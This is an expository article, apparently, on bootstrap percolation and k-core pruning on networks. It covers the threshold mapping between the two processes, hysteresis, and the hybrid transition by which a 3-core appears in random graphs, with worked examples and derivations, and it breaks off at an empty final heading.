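# Bootstrap percolation, k-core pruning and abrupt transitions in threshold dynamics

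## Threshold rules on networks and what a phase transition is

Bootstrap percolation and k-core pruning are two mathematical models of how change spreads through a network. In bootstrap percolation, a few units start out active, and any other unit becomes active once enough of its neighbours are active. In k-core pruning, every unit starts out in place, and a unit drops out once too few of its neighbours remain. Physicists devised the models for magnets and have since applied them to jammed granular materials, glasses and neuronal activity. The outcome in both models can shift abruptly. With a slightly larger starting group, or slightly heavier damage, most of the network can end up changed instead of a few units.

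### Networks and random graphs

A network (called a graph in mathematics) is a set of nodes together with links that join pairs of them. Two nodes joined by a link are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours. The mean degree, c, is the average degree over all nodes. Every link adds one to the degree of two nodes, so a network with n nodes and L links has c = 2L/n.

A network of six nodes is enough to show how both rules work. Nodes A, B, C and D all link to one another, E links to A, B and F, and F also links to C. The network has ten links and a mean degree of about 3.3, and F has the lowest degree, two.

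A connected component is a set of nodes in which every node can reach every other along links, and no link leads out of the set. In large networks, we want to know whether there is a giant component, which holds at least some fixed positive fraction of all nodes as the network grows. A component that stays at about a thousand nodes while the network grows from a million nodes to a billion is not giant.

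The standard test case is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of the n nodes is linked independently with the same small probability, c/(n − 1), where c is the mean degree. The degrees then follow a Poisson distribution, so most nodes have a degree not far from the average. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the component sizes. Below c = 1, every component is tiny, with on the order of log n nodes. Above c = 1, there is one giant component, and the others still have on the order of log n nodes. Exactly at c = 1, the largest component has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, which for a million nodes is around ten thousand, or 1% of the network.

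Many real networks have far more uneven degrees than this. To isolate the effect of the degrees, theorists use the configuration model, a random graph whose degree distribution they choose in advance. Each node gets as many loose link-ends as its degree, and one joins loose ends in random pairs until none remain. Here the condition for a giant component is less obvious than c > 1. Follow a random link to the node at its end. A high-degree node has more link-ends to arrive at, so this lands on a node of degree d with probability proportional to d, and d − 1 other links lead onward from there. The average number of onward links is therefore

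$$\frac{\langle d(d-1)\rangle}{\langle d\rangle},$$

where angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. A giant component exists when this number exceeds 1, which is the criterion that *The winner takes it all* (2013) uses. For a Poisson distribution the ratio works out at exactly c, hence the simpler rule for Erdős–Rényi graphs.

Large sparse networks of both types are locally tree-like, meaning that they have very few short loops. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with a million nodes and mean degree 5, two given neighbours of a node are linked with probability five in a million. The whole network has about 21 triangles on average, and a billion-node network with the same mean degree would have no more. Having so few short loops makes exact calculation possible. If a node's neighbours connect to each other only through that node, their states are independent once we set the node itself aside, so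 we can multiply their probabilities. Friendship networks and grids have many short loops, so results for tree-like networks do not automatically apply to them.

### The two rules

Bootstrap percolation needs an activation threshold r and a set of seeds, which are nodes that are active from the start regardless of their neighbours. Janson, Łuczak and colleagues (2010) state the usual rule in *Bootstrap percolation on the random graph G_{n,p}*. Every inactive node with at least r active neighbours becomes active, and this repeats until no inactive node qualifies. Active nodes stay active. When r = 1, activation spreads along links to every node connected to a seed. When r is 2 or more, a node needs multiple active neighbours, and the abrupt behaviour depends on this requirement.

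In the six-node network with r = 2 and seeds D and F, C activates first because both seeds are its neighbours. A and B then each have two active neighbours, C and D, so they activate in the second round, and E follows in the third. If the seeds are E and F instead, no other node activates, because A, B and C have one active neighbour each and D has none. Two seeds can activate the whole network or no other nodes, depending on where they are. Most theoretical work chooses seeds at random to deal with this.

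Some versions give each node its own threshold. Others set the threshold as a fraction of the node's degree, as Duncan Watts did in a model of how opinions spread.

The k-core of a network is its largest part in which every node has at least k neighbours inside that part. In *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks*, Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes describe how to find it by pruning. Pruning removes all nodes with fewer than k links, then all nodes left with fewer than k, and continues until every remaining node has at least k. In the six-node network with k = 3, F has two neighbours and is removed. This leaves E with two, so it is removed as well. A, B, C and D still have three each, so they are the 3-core. If D is deleted before pruning begins, removing F leaves C and E with two neighbours each. They are removed too, which leaves A and B with only each other, so deleting D alone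 destroys the whole 3-core.

*Equivalence of several generalized percolation models on networks* (2015) explains that, with suitably matched thresholds, pruning deletes the same nodes at each stage as bootstrap percolation activates.

### Why the order of updates does not matter

In the runs above, all eligible nodes updated together in each round. Updating them one at a time, in any order, gives the same final set on any network. In the bootstrap example, E could activate right after A and before B, because its neighbors A and F would already be active.

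To see why, suppose two runs start from the same seeds but update nodes in different orders, and the first run activates some node that the second leaves inactive. Let v be the first such node to activate in the first run. When v activated, it had at least r active neighbours. Those neighbours are also active at the end of the second run, since otherwise one of them would have been an earlier mismatch. So v still meets the threshold at the end of the second run but is inactive, which contradicts the assumption that the run had ended.

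The argument uses two properties of the rule. Flips are permanent, so a neighbour that has activated still counts later. Additional active neighbours never prevent a flip, so a node that is ready to activate stays ready whatever else activates in the meantime. Without the second property, the result can fail. Suppose a node activates only when *exactly* one neighbour is active, and take a triangle with one seed. Whichever of the other two nodes is updated first activates, which leaves the last node with two active neighbours, so it never activates.

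*Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026) gives a short proof that pruning leaves exactly the k-core. A node with fewer than k remaining neighbours cannot belong to any remaining subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours, so pruning never deletes a member of the k-core. When pruning stops, every node left has at least k neighbours, so the nodes left form the k-core.

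The order does affect which nodes flip early and how many are flipping at a given moment, which matters to anyone watching a cascade in progress. A mathematician who wants only the final size can use whichever order is easiest. Janson and colleagues take one active node at a time, put a mark on each of its neighbours, and activate a node when it collects its r-th mark. This turns the problem into one of counting independent random marks.

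A similar argument shows that adding seeds never shrinks the final active set, and neither does adding links when r is a fixed number. If the threshold is a fraction of the degree, an extra link to an inactive neighbour can increase the number of active neighbours a node needs and keep it inactive.

### Order parameters and kinds of transition

Physicists describe the final state by an order parameter, which here is the fraction of nodes that end up active or the fraction left in the core. A control parameter is a quantity varied between runs, such as the fraction f of nodes that are seeds, the mean degree c, or the fraction p of nodes that survive initial random damage. A phase transition occurs at a value of the control parameter where the order parameter of an infinitely large network does not change smoothly.

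Whether a transition is visible can depend on the choice of order parameter. In *Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks*, Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) analysed an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree 5 and an activation threshold of 3. As f rises, the active nodes first form a giant component, and the active fraction jumps only at a higher f. The first transition is not visible in the total number of active nodes.

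Ordinary percolation makes a good contrast with the threshold models, because it has no cascade. One removes nodes at random and looks at the largest component of what is left. Take a large random network in which every node has exactly four neighbours and let p fall. The equations that Li and colleagues give for the giant component, and those of Shukla (2009), in *Dynamics of bootstrap percolation*, for the 3-core, lead to these sizes as shares of the original nodes:

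| Surviving fraction p | Giant component | 3-core after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.89 | 89% | 70% |
| 0.88 | 88% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 43% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 22% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 6% | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The giant component shrinks through every intermediate size before vanishing at p = 1/3, so the transition is continuous. Near this threshold, the giant component's size is proportional to the distance between p and 1/3. The average size of the finite component around a random node grows without limit as p approaches 1/3 from either side. Physicists call such behaviour critical, meaning that a small local change can have effects at any distance.

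In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, the order parameter jumps. In the classical case, it does so without critical behaviour. Shi, Li and Deng (2026), in *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions*, characterise such a transition by a finite jump and a finite correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which fluctuations in different places are related. When water boils, for example, its density drops abruptly at the boiling point, but a degree below that it is still an ordinary liquid.

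The 3-core in the table differs in that its size jumps at p = 8/9 and also changes ever more steeply as p falls toward that threshold. The core holds 21/32 of the nodes, about 66%, when p is just above 8/9, and none when p is just below. At p = 0.90 it is 12.5 percentage points larger than it is just above the threshold. At p = 0.89, ten times closer to the threshold, it is still 4 points larger. The excess has shrunk by a factor of about 3.1, close to the square root of ten. It continues to shrink in proportion to the square root of the distance to the threshold, so the curve becomes infinitely steep there.

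A transition of this type is called hybrid, or mixed-order, because it combines a jump with critical behaviour on one side of it. *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019) includes the infinite slope in its definition, which excludes jumps approached at a finite slope. Shi and colleagues report that k-core percolation on locally tree-like networks is continuous for k = 1 and k = 2 and hybrid for k ≥ 3. The critical behaviour comes from clusters of nodes that would be removed if they lost one more neighbour, and these clusters grow as the threshold approaches.

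The critical side of the jump, where the square-root law holds, is the side from which the system approaches. *Heterogeneous-k-core versus Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks* (Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2010) found the law below the jump when seeds are added to a bootstrap process, and above it when support is withdrawn from a core. This may give some warning of the jump, since a network responds more and more strongly to small disturbances as it nears a hybrid transition, but shows no such increase before a classical first-order jump.

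All of this is exact only for infinite networks. In a finite network, the averaged curves are smooth. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026) note in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* that this smoothing makes the critical point hard to predict.

### Where the models and their names come from

Chalupa, Leath and Reich introduced "bootstrap percolation" in 1979 to study magnets with impurities. Some magnetic atoms keep their magnetism only if enough of their neighbours are magnetic. As non-magnetic atoms replace magnetic ones, some of the remaining magnetic atoms lose their magnetism too, which can cause others to lose theirs. Adler and Lev acknowledge in *Bootstrap Percolation* that Pollak and Riess had independently proposed the idea in 1975.

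The magnet model removes atoms that have too few neighbours, so the first "bootstrap percolation" was what researchers now call k-core percolation. Shi and colleagues describe the current convention, in which bootstrap percolation means activation from seeds and k-core percolation means pruning, but the older sense lasted well into the 2000s. Adler and Lev use it, as does Shukla, and Goltsev and colleagues put both names in one title. The difference can mislead a reader who is looking for numbers. For example, Shukla's bootstrap threshold of 8/9 for the four-neighbour network is the fraction of nodes that must be present for a core to exist. In the modern sense, it would mean that eight in nine nodes must be seeds before activation spreads.

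## Why threshold activation and k-core pruning are one process

Threshold activation is also a pruning process if we count a node's inactive neighbours instead of its active ones. A node with four neighbours, three of them active, has one inactive neighbour, so any rule about the number of active neighbours can be rewritten as a rule about the number of inactive ones.

### The threshold mapping

Take a node of degree d that activates once at least r of its neighbours are active. If a of its neighbours are active, the other d − a are not, and

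$$a \ge r \iff d - a \le d - r \iff d - a < d - r + 1.$$

So the node activates exactly when fewer than d − r + 1 inactive neighbours remain. That is pruning with the threshold

$$k = d - r + 1.$$

Whole cascades match when both processes run on the same network and pruning begins by deleting the nodes that serve as seeds in the activation run. The active nodes in one run are then the same as the deleted nodes in the other at the start. If the two sets agree after some round, each remaining node has as many active neighbors in one run as deleted neighbors in the other, so the nodes that activate in the next round are the same ones that are deleted. The sets therefore agree after every round, and the nodes that never activate are exactly the nodes that survive pruning. This argument doesn't require the network to be large, random or tree-like, so the mapping also holds on grids and friendship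 networks.

At one extreme, r = 1, the pruning threshold is d, so losing a single neighbour removes the node. At the other, r = d, the threshold is 1, so the node stays until it loses its last neighbour. A seed behaves like a node with r = 0. Its pruning threshold is d + 1, which is more neighbours than it has, so pruning removes it at once.

Janson (2008), in *On percolation in random graphs with given vertex degrees*, states the mapping for networks in which every node has the same degree, and uses it to derive a theorem about activation from one about cores. The mapping also applies to the four-neighbour network of the previous section, where the 3-core corresponds to an activation threshold of r = 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. Since the core contains 78% of the nodes at p = 0.90, 22% end up active when 10% are seeds. The core collapses at p = 8/9, so activation takes over the network once the seeds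 exceed 1/9 of it, about 11%. Just below that point, only 34% of the nodes end up active.

### The triangular prism, worked both ways

The triangular prism has six nodes. A, B and C form one triangle, A', B' and C' form another, and three edges join A to A', B to B' and C to C'. Every node has degree 3. With an activation threshold of 2, the pruning threshold is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

| Seeds | Round | Activation | Pruning |
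|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | C has two active neighbours and activates | C has only C' left and drops out |
| A, B | 2 | A', B' and C' have one active neighbour each, so the process stops | A', B' and C' have two neighbours left each, so the process stops |
| A, B, A' | 1 | C and B' have two active neighbours each and activate | C and B' have only C' left and drop out |
| A, B, A' | 2 | C' has three active neighbours and activates | C' has no neighbours left and drops out |

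Seeds A and B flip only C, and the triangle A'B'C' is the 2-core of the graph that remains after removing the seeds. Adding A' as a third seed flips every node, because the remaining nodes C, C' and B' form a path, which has no 2-core.

Pruning also makes it easier to see which seeds will activate the whole network. If every node in a finite group has at least two neighbours inside the group, the group must contain a closed loop, because a walker can always leave a node by a different link from the one it arrived on and must eventually return to a node it has visited. Any loop without a seed survives pruning, since each of its nodes keeps two neighbours. So when all degrees are 3 and the activation threshold is 2, the seeds activate every node exactly when every loop contains at least one seed. On the prism, seeds A and A' leave the square B, C, C', B' intact and activate no other node. Seeds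 A and B' leave only the path B, C, C', A', so they activate all six nodes, unlike A and B.

### Other spreading models as threshold models

Joel Miller extends the mapping to a wider family in *Equivalence of several generalized percolation models on networks*. His starting point is the Watts threshold model in its general form, where each node has its own threshold, which may depend on its degree or on chance. Suitable thresholds reproduce several other models:

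| Process | Threshold of a node with degree d |
|---|---|
| Site percolation, which keeps each node with probability p | 0 with probability p, otherwise d + 1 |
| k-core pruning | d − k + 1 |
| Bootstrap percolation | 0 for seeds, r for all other nodes |
| Generalized epidemic process | m with probability p_m(1 − p_1)…(1 − p_{m−1}) |

In site percolation, a node with threshold 0 starts active and one with threshold d + 1 can never activate, so the active nodes are the ones kept. In the k-core row, the active nodes are the ones pruned.

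The generalized epidemic process is the least obvious entry because it involves chance at every contact. A node's first infected neighbour infects it with probability p_1. If that fails, the second does so with probability p_2, and so on. If all the random numbers are drawn in advance, they determine which contact would be the first to succeed, and that contact's position in the sequence is the node's threshold. Suppose p_1 is 0.1 and every later probability is 0.5. Then 10% of nodes have a threshold of 1, 45% have a threshold of 2, and 22.5% have a threshold of 3. The process therefore gives the same distribution of final outcomes as a fixed rule with randomly assigned thresholds.

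Miller treats unreliable contact in the same way. If a node needs two messages and each active neighbour's message gets through with probability one half, then a quarter of such nodes need two active neighbours, another quarter need three, and the rest need more. The equivalence is more limited for bond percolation, which deletes links at random. The right random thresholds reproduce the component around one starting node, but the process must be restarted to find each of the others. All of these equivalences concern the final state and require that a node never changes back.

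To use the mapping when the threshold is a fraction φ of a node's neighbours, as in Watts's original model, convert the fraction to a count by rounding up, so that r = ⌈φd⌉. The pruning threshold is then ⌊(1 − φ)d⌋ + 1. For φ = 0.25 this gives:

| Degree | Active neighbours needed to activate | Inactive neighbours needed to stay inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 |
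| 20 | 5 | 16 |

Watts called a node vulnerable if a single active neighbour is enough to flip it. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that this requires φ to be at most 1/d, so the vulnerable nodes here are those with at most four neighbours. *Mitigation of cascading failures in complex networks* notes that under a fractional rule, unlike a fixed count, a person with many friends needs more adopters among them before changing behaviour. Converting a fraction to a count is easy to get wrong, because "at least half" of four neighbours is two, but "more than half" is three.

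### What the mapping does not preserve

Because k = d − r + 1 depends on the degree d, using the same k for every node gives activation thresholds r that vary with degree, and vice versa, unless all degrees are equal. The six-node network of the previous section has degrees of 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. Pruning it to its 3-core corresponds to activation thresholds of 2 for A, B and C, 1 for D and E, and 0 for F. F activates without any active neighbours, E follows, and A, B, C and D stay inactive, which are the same four nodes that remained after pruning.

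Looking for the 2-core because the activation threshold is 2 would give the wrong answer on this network. In the previous section, seeds D and F activated all six nodes when every node had an activation threshold of 2. If we delete D and F and then prune with a threshold of 2 for every node, A, B, C and E all survive. The correct pruning thresholds are 3 for A, B and C, 2 for D and E, and 1 for F. With these thresholds, no nodes survive after we delete D and F and prune.

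Di Muro, Valdez and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into bootstrap percolation*, prove the mapping for large random networks with any distribution of degrees and thresholds. The round-by-round argument already covers each individual network, so the main gain is that the standard equations for the two models turn into each other. Their simplest example is a random network in which every node has degree 3 and an activation threshold of 2. Let f be the fraction of seeds, and let Z be the probability that a random link leads to a node that is active without help from the node at the near end. The far node is either a seed, or a non-seed whose two other neighbours are both active, so

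$$Z = f + (1-f)Z^2.$$

For the core, let Y be the probability that a link from a surviving node leads to another survivor. The far node must escape the initial deletion and have at least one survivor among its two other neighbours, so

$$Y = (1-f)\left[1-(1-Y)^2\right].$$

Substituting Y = 1 − Z into the second equation gives the first, so the fractions of active and surviving nodes add up to 1 for every f. At f = 0.1, for example, 13.1% of the nodes become active and 86.9% remain in the core.

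The sizes of the giant components do not add up in this way. In the same network, Di Muro and colleagues find that a giant component of active nodes first appears at f = 1/8. About 17% of the nodes are active by then, all in small clusters. The other 83% form the core, and almost all of them belong to one giant component. From f = 1/8 until the core disappears at f = 1/2, the network has two giant components, one active and one inactive. We therefore cannot infer from a connected core whether the active nodes are connected.

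An earlier equation by Baxter and colleagues predicted that the active giant component first appears at f = 1/4. It omitted links along which the near node supplies the last activation the far node needs. Simulations with a million nodes agree with the corrected equation. The correction does not change the total active fraction or the position of any jump in it.

### Why one comparison found two different structures

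The mapping seems to contradict Baxter and colleagues, who wrote that the two processes "do not map onto each other". They compared bootstrap percolation with a k-core in which a fraction f of nodes had a threshold of 1 instead of being seeds. In both models, the other nodes needed at least k active neighbours, with k at least 3. The giant component that survived pruning was always larger than the one that activation built.

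On the prism, the same thing happens with seeds A and B and a requirement of two active neighbours. Activation from the seeds reaches C and stops, with three nodes active. If we instead start with all six nodes active and remove any with fewer than two active neighbours, all six stay, because each has three. The two results differ in the triangle A'B'C'. Each of its nodes has one active neighbour outside the triangle, so it needs at least one more inside. The three nodes therefore stay inactive if they all start inactive, and stay active if they all start active.

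Miller resolves the conflict by pointing out that Baxter and colleagues compared the nodes that activate with the nodes that *survive* pruning. The nodes that activate instead match those that pruning *deletes*, once the thresholds are converted. Both findings are correct. The mapping describes one cascade in two ways, while Baxter and colleagues compare two cascades under nearly the same rule, one growing from a nearly inactive network and the other shrinking from a fully active one. The rules differ slightly because a node with no neighbours can be a seed but cannot meet a threshold of 1.

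### The smallest and largest stable states

In a variant of this process, active nodes can become inactive again. Seeds always stay active, and every other node is active when at least r of its neighbours are active and inactive otherwise. A state is stable if no node would change.

If only the seeds start active, the first update can only add nodes. More active neighbours never cause a node to deactivate, so each later update keeps the nodes already active, and the active set grows until it reaches a stable state. Every stable state contains the seeds, so by the same reasoning it contains every node that this process adds. The process therefore ends in the smallest stable state, which is the outcome of ordinary bootstrap percolation. If all nodes start active, updates can only remove nodes, and the process ends in the largest stable state. All other stable states lie between these two. Without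 seeds, the prism has four stable states: all nodes inactive, either triangle active by itself, and all nodes active.

The same structure appears in economic games where people prefer to act only if enough of their contacts do. In *Network Threshold Games*, Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) allow each player a different threshold and use cores to describe the equilibria. They rescale the links so that all players share one threshold, and the players who act in the largest equilibrium are then exactly the core of the rescaled network. For the smallest equilibrium, they reverse the game to consider who prefers not to act, and the players who act are those outside the core of the reversed game.

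The reversed thresholds in Langtry and colleagues are d − k, where k is now the number of acting neighbours that makes a player willing to act. The mapping above, d − r + 1, has an extra 1 because the game treats ties differently. A player with exactly k acting neighbours is indifferent, and in the smallest equilibrium an indifferent player does not act. Such a player needs k + 1 acting neighbours, and substituting r = k + 1 into d − r + 1 gives d − k.

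Their worked example has eight players, one of whom acts whatever the others do. Only that player acts in the smallest equilibrium, three players act in another, and six act in the largest. Players reach the smallest if they all start out not acting and each responds to what the others are doing. If everyone also gains when others act, the largest is better for the group, and the players would choose it if they could coordinate. The network and preferences are the same in every case, so even exact knowledge of both is not enough to predict the outcome without the starting state.

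### Why removing the trigger need not undo the flip

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. On the prism, if we hold A and B active until C activates and then let them follow the same rule as the other nodes, all three stay active because each has two active neighbours in the triangle.

We can also use the threshold mapping to work out how hard it is to reverse a flip. A node with d neighbours that activates when r of them are active deactivates when d − r + 1 of them are inactive. If it has ten neighbours and needs three to activate, eight must be inactive before it switches off.

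For a whole network the gap can be large. In a random network with four neighbours per node and r = 2, random seeds totalling just over 1/9 of the nodes activate everything. Each node then has four active neighbours and needs only two, so releasing all the seeds changes nothing. Switching the network off requires holding some nodes inactive, and the nodes that remain active are the 2-core of the rest. Shi and colleagues note that on tree-like networks the 2-core disappears at the same point as the giant component. In this network, that happens when the fraction of nodes not held falls to 1/3. If the held nodes are chosen at random, two-thirds of the network must therefore be held inactive to switch it off, six times as many nodes as it took to switch it on.

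Baxter and colleagues describe their two processes as the branches of a hysteresis loop. The system follows the activation branch as the seed fraction rises and the pruning branch as that fraction falls. They compare the jump at the end of a branch with the behaviour of a magnet heated too quickly to reach equilibrium. The magnet stays magnetised past the temperature at which it would normally lose its magnetisation, then loses it all at once when the magnetised state is no longer possible.

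A trigger may still have to last long enough for the flipped nodes to support one another. Suppose A and B' on the prism start active but follow the rule from the first round, with all nodes updating together. Neither has an active neighbour, so both switch off just as B and A' switch on. The two pairs then alternate forever. If A and B' are instead held active for one round, B and A' join them, and the four form a square in which each node has two active neighbours. The whole prism then activates and stays active.

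*Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) gives a similar example, in which one player sets off a global cascade if adoption is permanent but not if players can change back. Any player who can set off a global cascade in the reversible version can also do so in the permanent one. The contagion threshold, the highest fractional threshold at which a small group can start such a cascade, is the same in both versions.

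Activating a whole network can take many more seeds if nodes can switch off than if activation is permanent. Jeger and Zehmakan (2018), in *Dynamic Monopolies in Reversible Bootstrap Percolation*, worked out the smallest number of seeds that can eventually activate a whole grid whose opposite edges are joined, when the seeds can be placed anywhere. On a large square grid with a threshold of 3, it takes about a third of the nodes if activation is permanent and about two-thirds if nodes can switch off. For reversible activation to last, some active nodes have to keep one another active, and a group does so if each member has at least r neighbours inside it, which is the k-core condition with k = r.

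Hysteresis also appears when contact is random and adopters keep lapsing. *Double transitions and hysteresis in heterogeneous contagion processes* (Kook, Choi and Min, 2021) simulates random networks of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree of 10. In each step, adopters lapsed unless contact with other adopters persuaded them again. One contact was enough for a fifth of the nodes, and the rest needed five. When the probability of contact along each link was about 0.8, runs that started with 1% adopters settled at low adoption, and runs that started with 99% settled at high adoption. Once adoption was high, it fell back only when the contact probability dropped well below the value at which adoption had first jumped. Kook and colleagues attribute this to adopters in the densely connected core of the network.

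*Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) finds the same dependence on the starting state in a model where population-wide feedback strengthens spreading. Within a range of spreading rates, populations that start below an unstable intermediate level of activity return to inactivity, while those that start above it settle into lasting activity.

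## How a k-core appears all at once in a random graph

Suppose someone builds an Erdős–Rényi graph by adding random links one at a time, and runs the pruning rule with k = 3 after each new link. Pruning removes every node until, at some point, adding a single link lets about 27% of the nodes survive. In a network of a million nodes, this happens at around 1.68 million links, or a mean degree of about 3.351. Both the 27% and the 3.351 mean degree come from one equation with one unknown.

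### Deriving the size of the core

Pick a random link and follow it to the node at its far end. Let y be the probability that the far node survives pruning, given that the near node stays in place. The near node already counts as one of the k neighbours that the far node needs, so at least k − 1 more must come from its other links. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree c, the number of other links has a Poisson distribution with mean c. Each leads to a node that survives with probability y, and these survivals are independent because the graph is locally tree-like. If we keep each item of a Poisson-distributed number with probability y, the number kept is also Poisson-distributed, with mean cy. Therefore

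$$y = P(\text{Poisson}(cy) \ge k-1).$$

It is easier to work with x = cy, the average number of neighbours that can support a node. Multiplying both sides by c gives

$$x = c\,P(\text{Poisson}(x) \ge k-1).$$

On the right, c is the average number of neighbours a node has before pruning, and the probability is the chance that any one of them has enough support of its own. A node picked at random, unlike one reached along a link, has no neighbour guaranteed. It needs k supporting neighbours instead of k − 1, so

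$$\text{core fraction} = P(\text{Poisson}(x) \ge k).$$

For k of 2 or more, x = 0 always solves the equation for x and describes a network without a core. If there are also positive solutions, the largest is the right one. We can see why by starting with y = 1, which treats every neighbour as a survivor, and repeatedly putting the result back into the equation for y. Each pass accounts for one more round of pruning. The values can only fall, so they settle at the first solution they reach from above, which is the largest. With k = 3 and c = 4, y falls to 0.908, 0.878 and 0.865, and settles at 0.856, so x is about 3.42 and 66% of the nodes are in the core. With k = 3 and c = 3, y falls to 0.801, 0.692, 0.614 and 0.550, and continues down to zero.

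### The threshold for k = 3

To find where positive solutions begin, divide by the probability:

$$c = \frac{x}{P(\text{Poisson}(x) \ge k-1)}.$$

We can choose a value of x and calculate the mean degree for which it is a solution. For k = 3, the probability is 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x).

| x | P(Poisson(x) ≥ 2) | Mean degree c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 5.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.264 | 3.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.442 | 3.392 |
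| 1.79 | 0.534 | 3.351 |
| 2.0 | 0.594 | 3.367 |
| 2.5 | 0.713 | 3.508 |
| 3.0 | 0.801 | 3.746 |
| 4.0 | 0.908 | 4.403 |

As x increases, the mean degree c falls to a minimum of 3.351 and then rises again. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = 1 + x + x², so the minimum is at x = 1.793. Below c = 3.351, no positive x solves the equation, so there is no core. At c = 3.351, the solution is x = 1.793, and P(Poisson(1.793) ≥ 3) is 0.268. The smallest core this equation allows therefore contains 27% of the nodes.

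The same calculation works for larger k:

| k | x at the threshold | Threshold mean degree | Nodes with at least k neighbours before pruning | Core when it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.79 | 3.351 | 65% | 27% |
| 4 | 3.38 | 5.149 | 76% | 44% |
| 5 | 4.88 | 6.799 | 81% | 54% |

The threshold is hard to detect from the degrees alone. Just below c = 3.351, 65% of the nodes still have three or more neighbours, yet pruning removes them all. When the core first appears, it is fragile, because about 60% of its nodes have exactly three neighbours inside it and would drop out if they lost one.

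The threshold formula comes from *Sudden emergence of a giant k-core in a random graph* (Pittel, Spencer and Wormald, 1996). The paper gave a slightly high value of 6.81 for k = 5, which *Critical dynamics of the k-core pruning process* (Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2015) later put at 6.7993. For large k, the threshold mean degree is roughly k + √(k log k), which exceeds k by a proportion that shrinks as k grows.

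### Why the 2-core starts from zero

For k = 2, a node reached along a link needs only one more supporting neighbour. The formula becomes

$$c = \frac{x}{1-e^{-x}},$$

which tends to 1 as x approaches zero and rises from there, without a dip. Every c above 1 therefore has exactly one positive solution, and x is tiny when c is only just above 1. At c = 1.1, the 2-core holds 1.65% of the nodes. At c = 1.01, it holds 0.02%.

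The giant component also appears at c = 1, and for k = 2 the probability y equals the fraction of nodes in it. It holds 17.6% of the nodes at c = 1.1 and 2.0% at c = 1.01, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance from the threshold, while the 2-core shrinks with the square of that distance. *The k-core and branching processes* (Riordan, 2007) describes the 2-core as the network's loops and the paths that join them. The 2-core shrinks faster because a giant component that has only just formed is nearly a tree, so pruning removes almost all of it.

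The difference between k = 2 and k = 3 comes from what happens when support is scarce. If x is small, the chance of having at least one supporting neighbour is about x, so for k = 2 each pass through the equation multiplies x by about c. When c is above 1, even a very small amount of support can sustain itself. For k = 3, a node reached along a link needs two more supporting neighbours, and the chance of having both is only about x²/2, so each pass replaces x with about cx²/2. With c = 4, one pass reduces x from 0.01 to about 0.0002. A denser network does not prevent this, because for any fixed c a small enough x will shrink. A 3-core spread thinly over a random graph therefore cannot sustain itself, so the 3-core has to be large when it first appears.

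The tree-based calculation would miss a 3-core made of only a few nodes, but a counting argument shows that such a core is very unlikely. A 3-core with s nodes has at least 3s/2 links. There are on the order of n^s ways to choose the nodes, and each link exists with probability of about c/n, so the expected number of such cores is on the order of n^(−s/2). The smallest possible 3-core is four nodes that all link to one another. In a million-node graph with mean degree 3, the expected number of these is about 3 × 10^(−11).

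For k = 2, the same group needs only s links, and the powers of n cancel. A random graph of any size has c³/6 triangles on average, so small 2-cores are common even below c = 1. In *A simple solution to the k-core problem*, Janson and Luczak (2005) extended the count to groups whose size grows with n, and proved that for k ≥ 3 a large random graph almost certainly has no k-core smaller than some fixed fraction of its nodes.

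### How two solutions meet and vanish

The first table can be plotted with x on the horizontal axis and c on the vertical axis. For k = 3, the curve falls steeply from the left, reaches its minimum at x = 1.793 and rises to the right. The solutions are the points where a horizontal line at the network's mean degree crosses this curve. At c = 4, the line crosses at x = 0.88 and x = 3.42. As c decreases, the two crossings move closer together until they merge at c = 3.351. Below that value, the line misses the curve.

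At c = 4, one pass through the equation raises any x between 0.88 and 3.42 and lowers any positive x outside that range. Repeated updating therefore moves values near 3.42 toward it and values near 0.88 away from it, so the solution at 3.42 is stable and the one at 0.88 is unstable. In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable solution merge and disappear, and Janson and Luczak identify the k-core threshold as a bifurcation of this kind. Below the threshold, x falls to zero, but if c is only just below it, x first stays near 1.793 for many rounds.

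This picture also explains the square-root law. Near its lowest point, a smooth curve is close to a parabola, so the height of the line above the minimum is proportional to the square of the distance from the minimum to either crossing. Solving for the right-hand crossing when k = 3 gives

$$x \approx 1.793 + 1.56\sqrt{c-3.351}.$$

The core fraction changes smoothly with x, at a rate of 0.268 per unit of x at this point. Multiplying the two rates gives

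$$\text{core fraction} \approx 0.268 + 0.416\sqrt{c-3.351}.$$

In a network of a billion nodes, the first 500,000 links beyond the threshold raise c by 0.001 and add about 13 million nodes to the core, or 27 nodes per link. Over the first 5 million links, the average falls to about 9. Janson and Luczak (2008), in *Asymptotic normality of the k-core in random graphs*, presume, without proof, that the graph contains many fairly large groups in which only a few nodes fall short of k neighbours, so the core quickly absorbs these groups.

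The same derivation works for every k ≥ 3, with different numbers. The curve always has one smooth minimum at a positive x, so the jump and the square root occur together. For k = 2, c is lowest at x = 0, where the core has no nodes, so neither occurs. Shi and colleagues checked the k = 3 case by simulating Erdős–Rényi graphs at and around the threshold. They averaged only over runs that ended with a core, because including the empty ones blurs the jump into a smooth rise. In larger graphs, the core size at the threshold was closer to the predicted 0.2676, and the slope just above the threshold was steeper.

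### What mathematicians have proved

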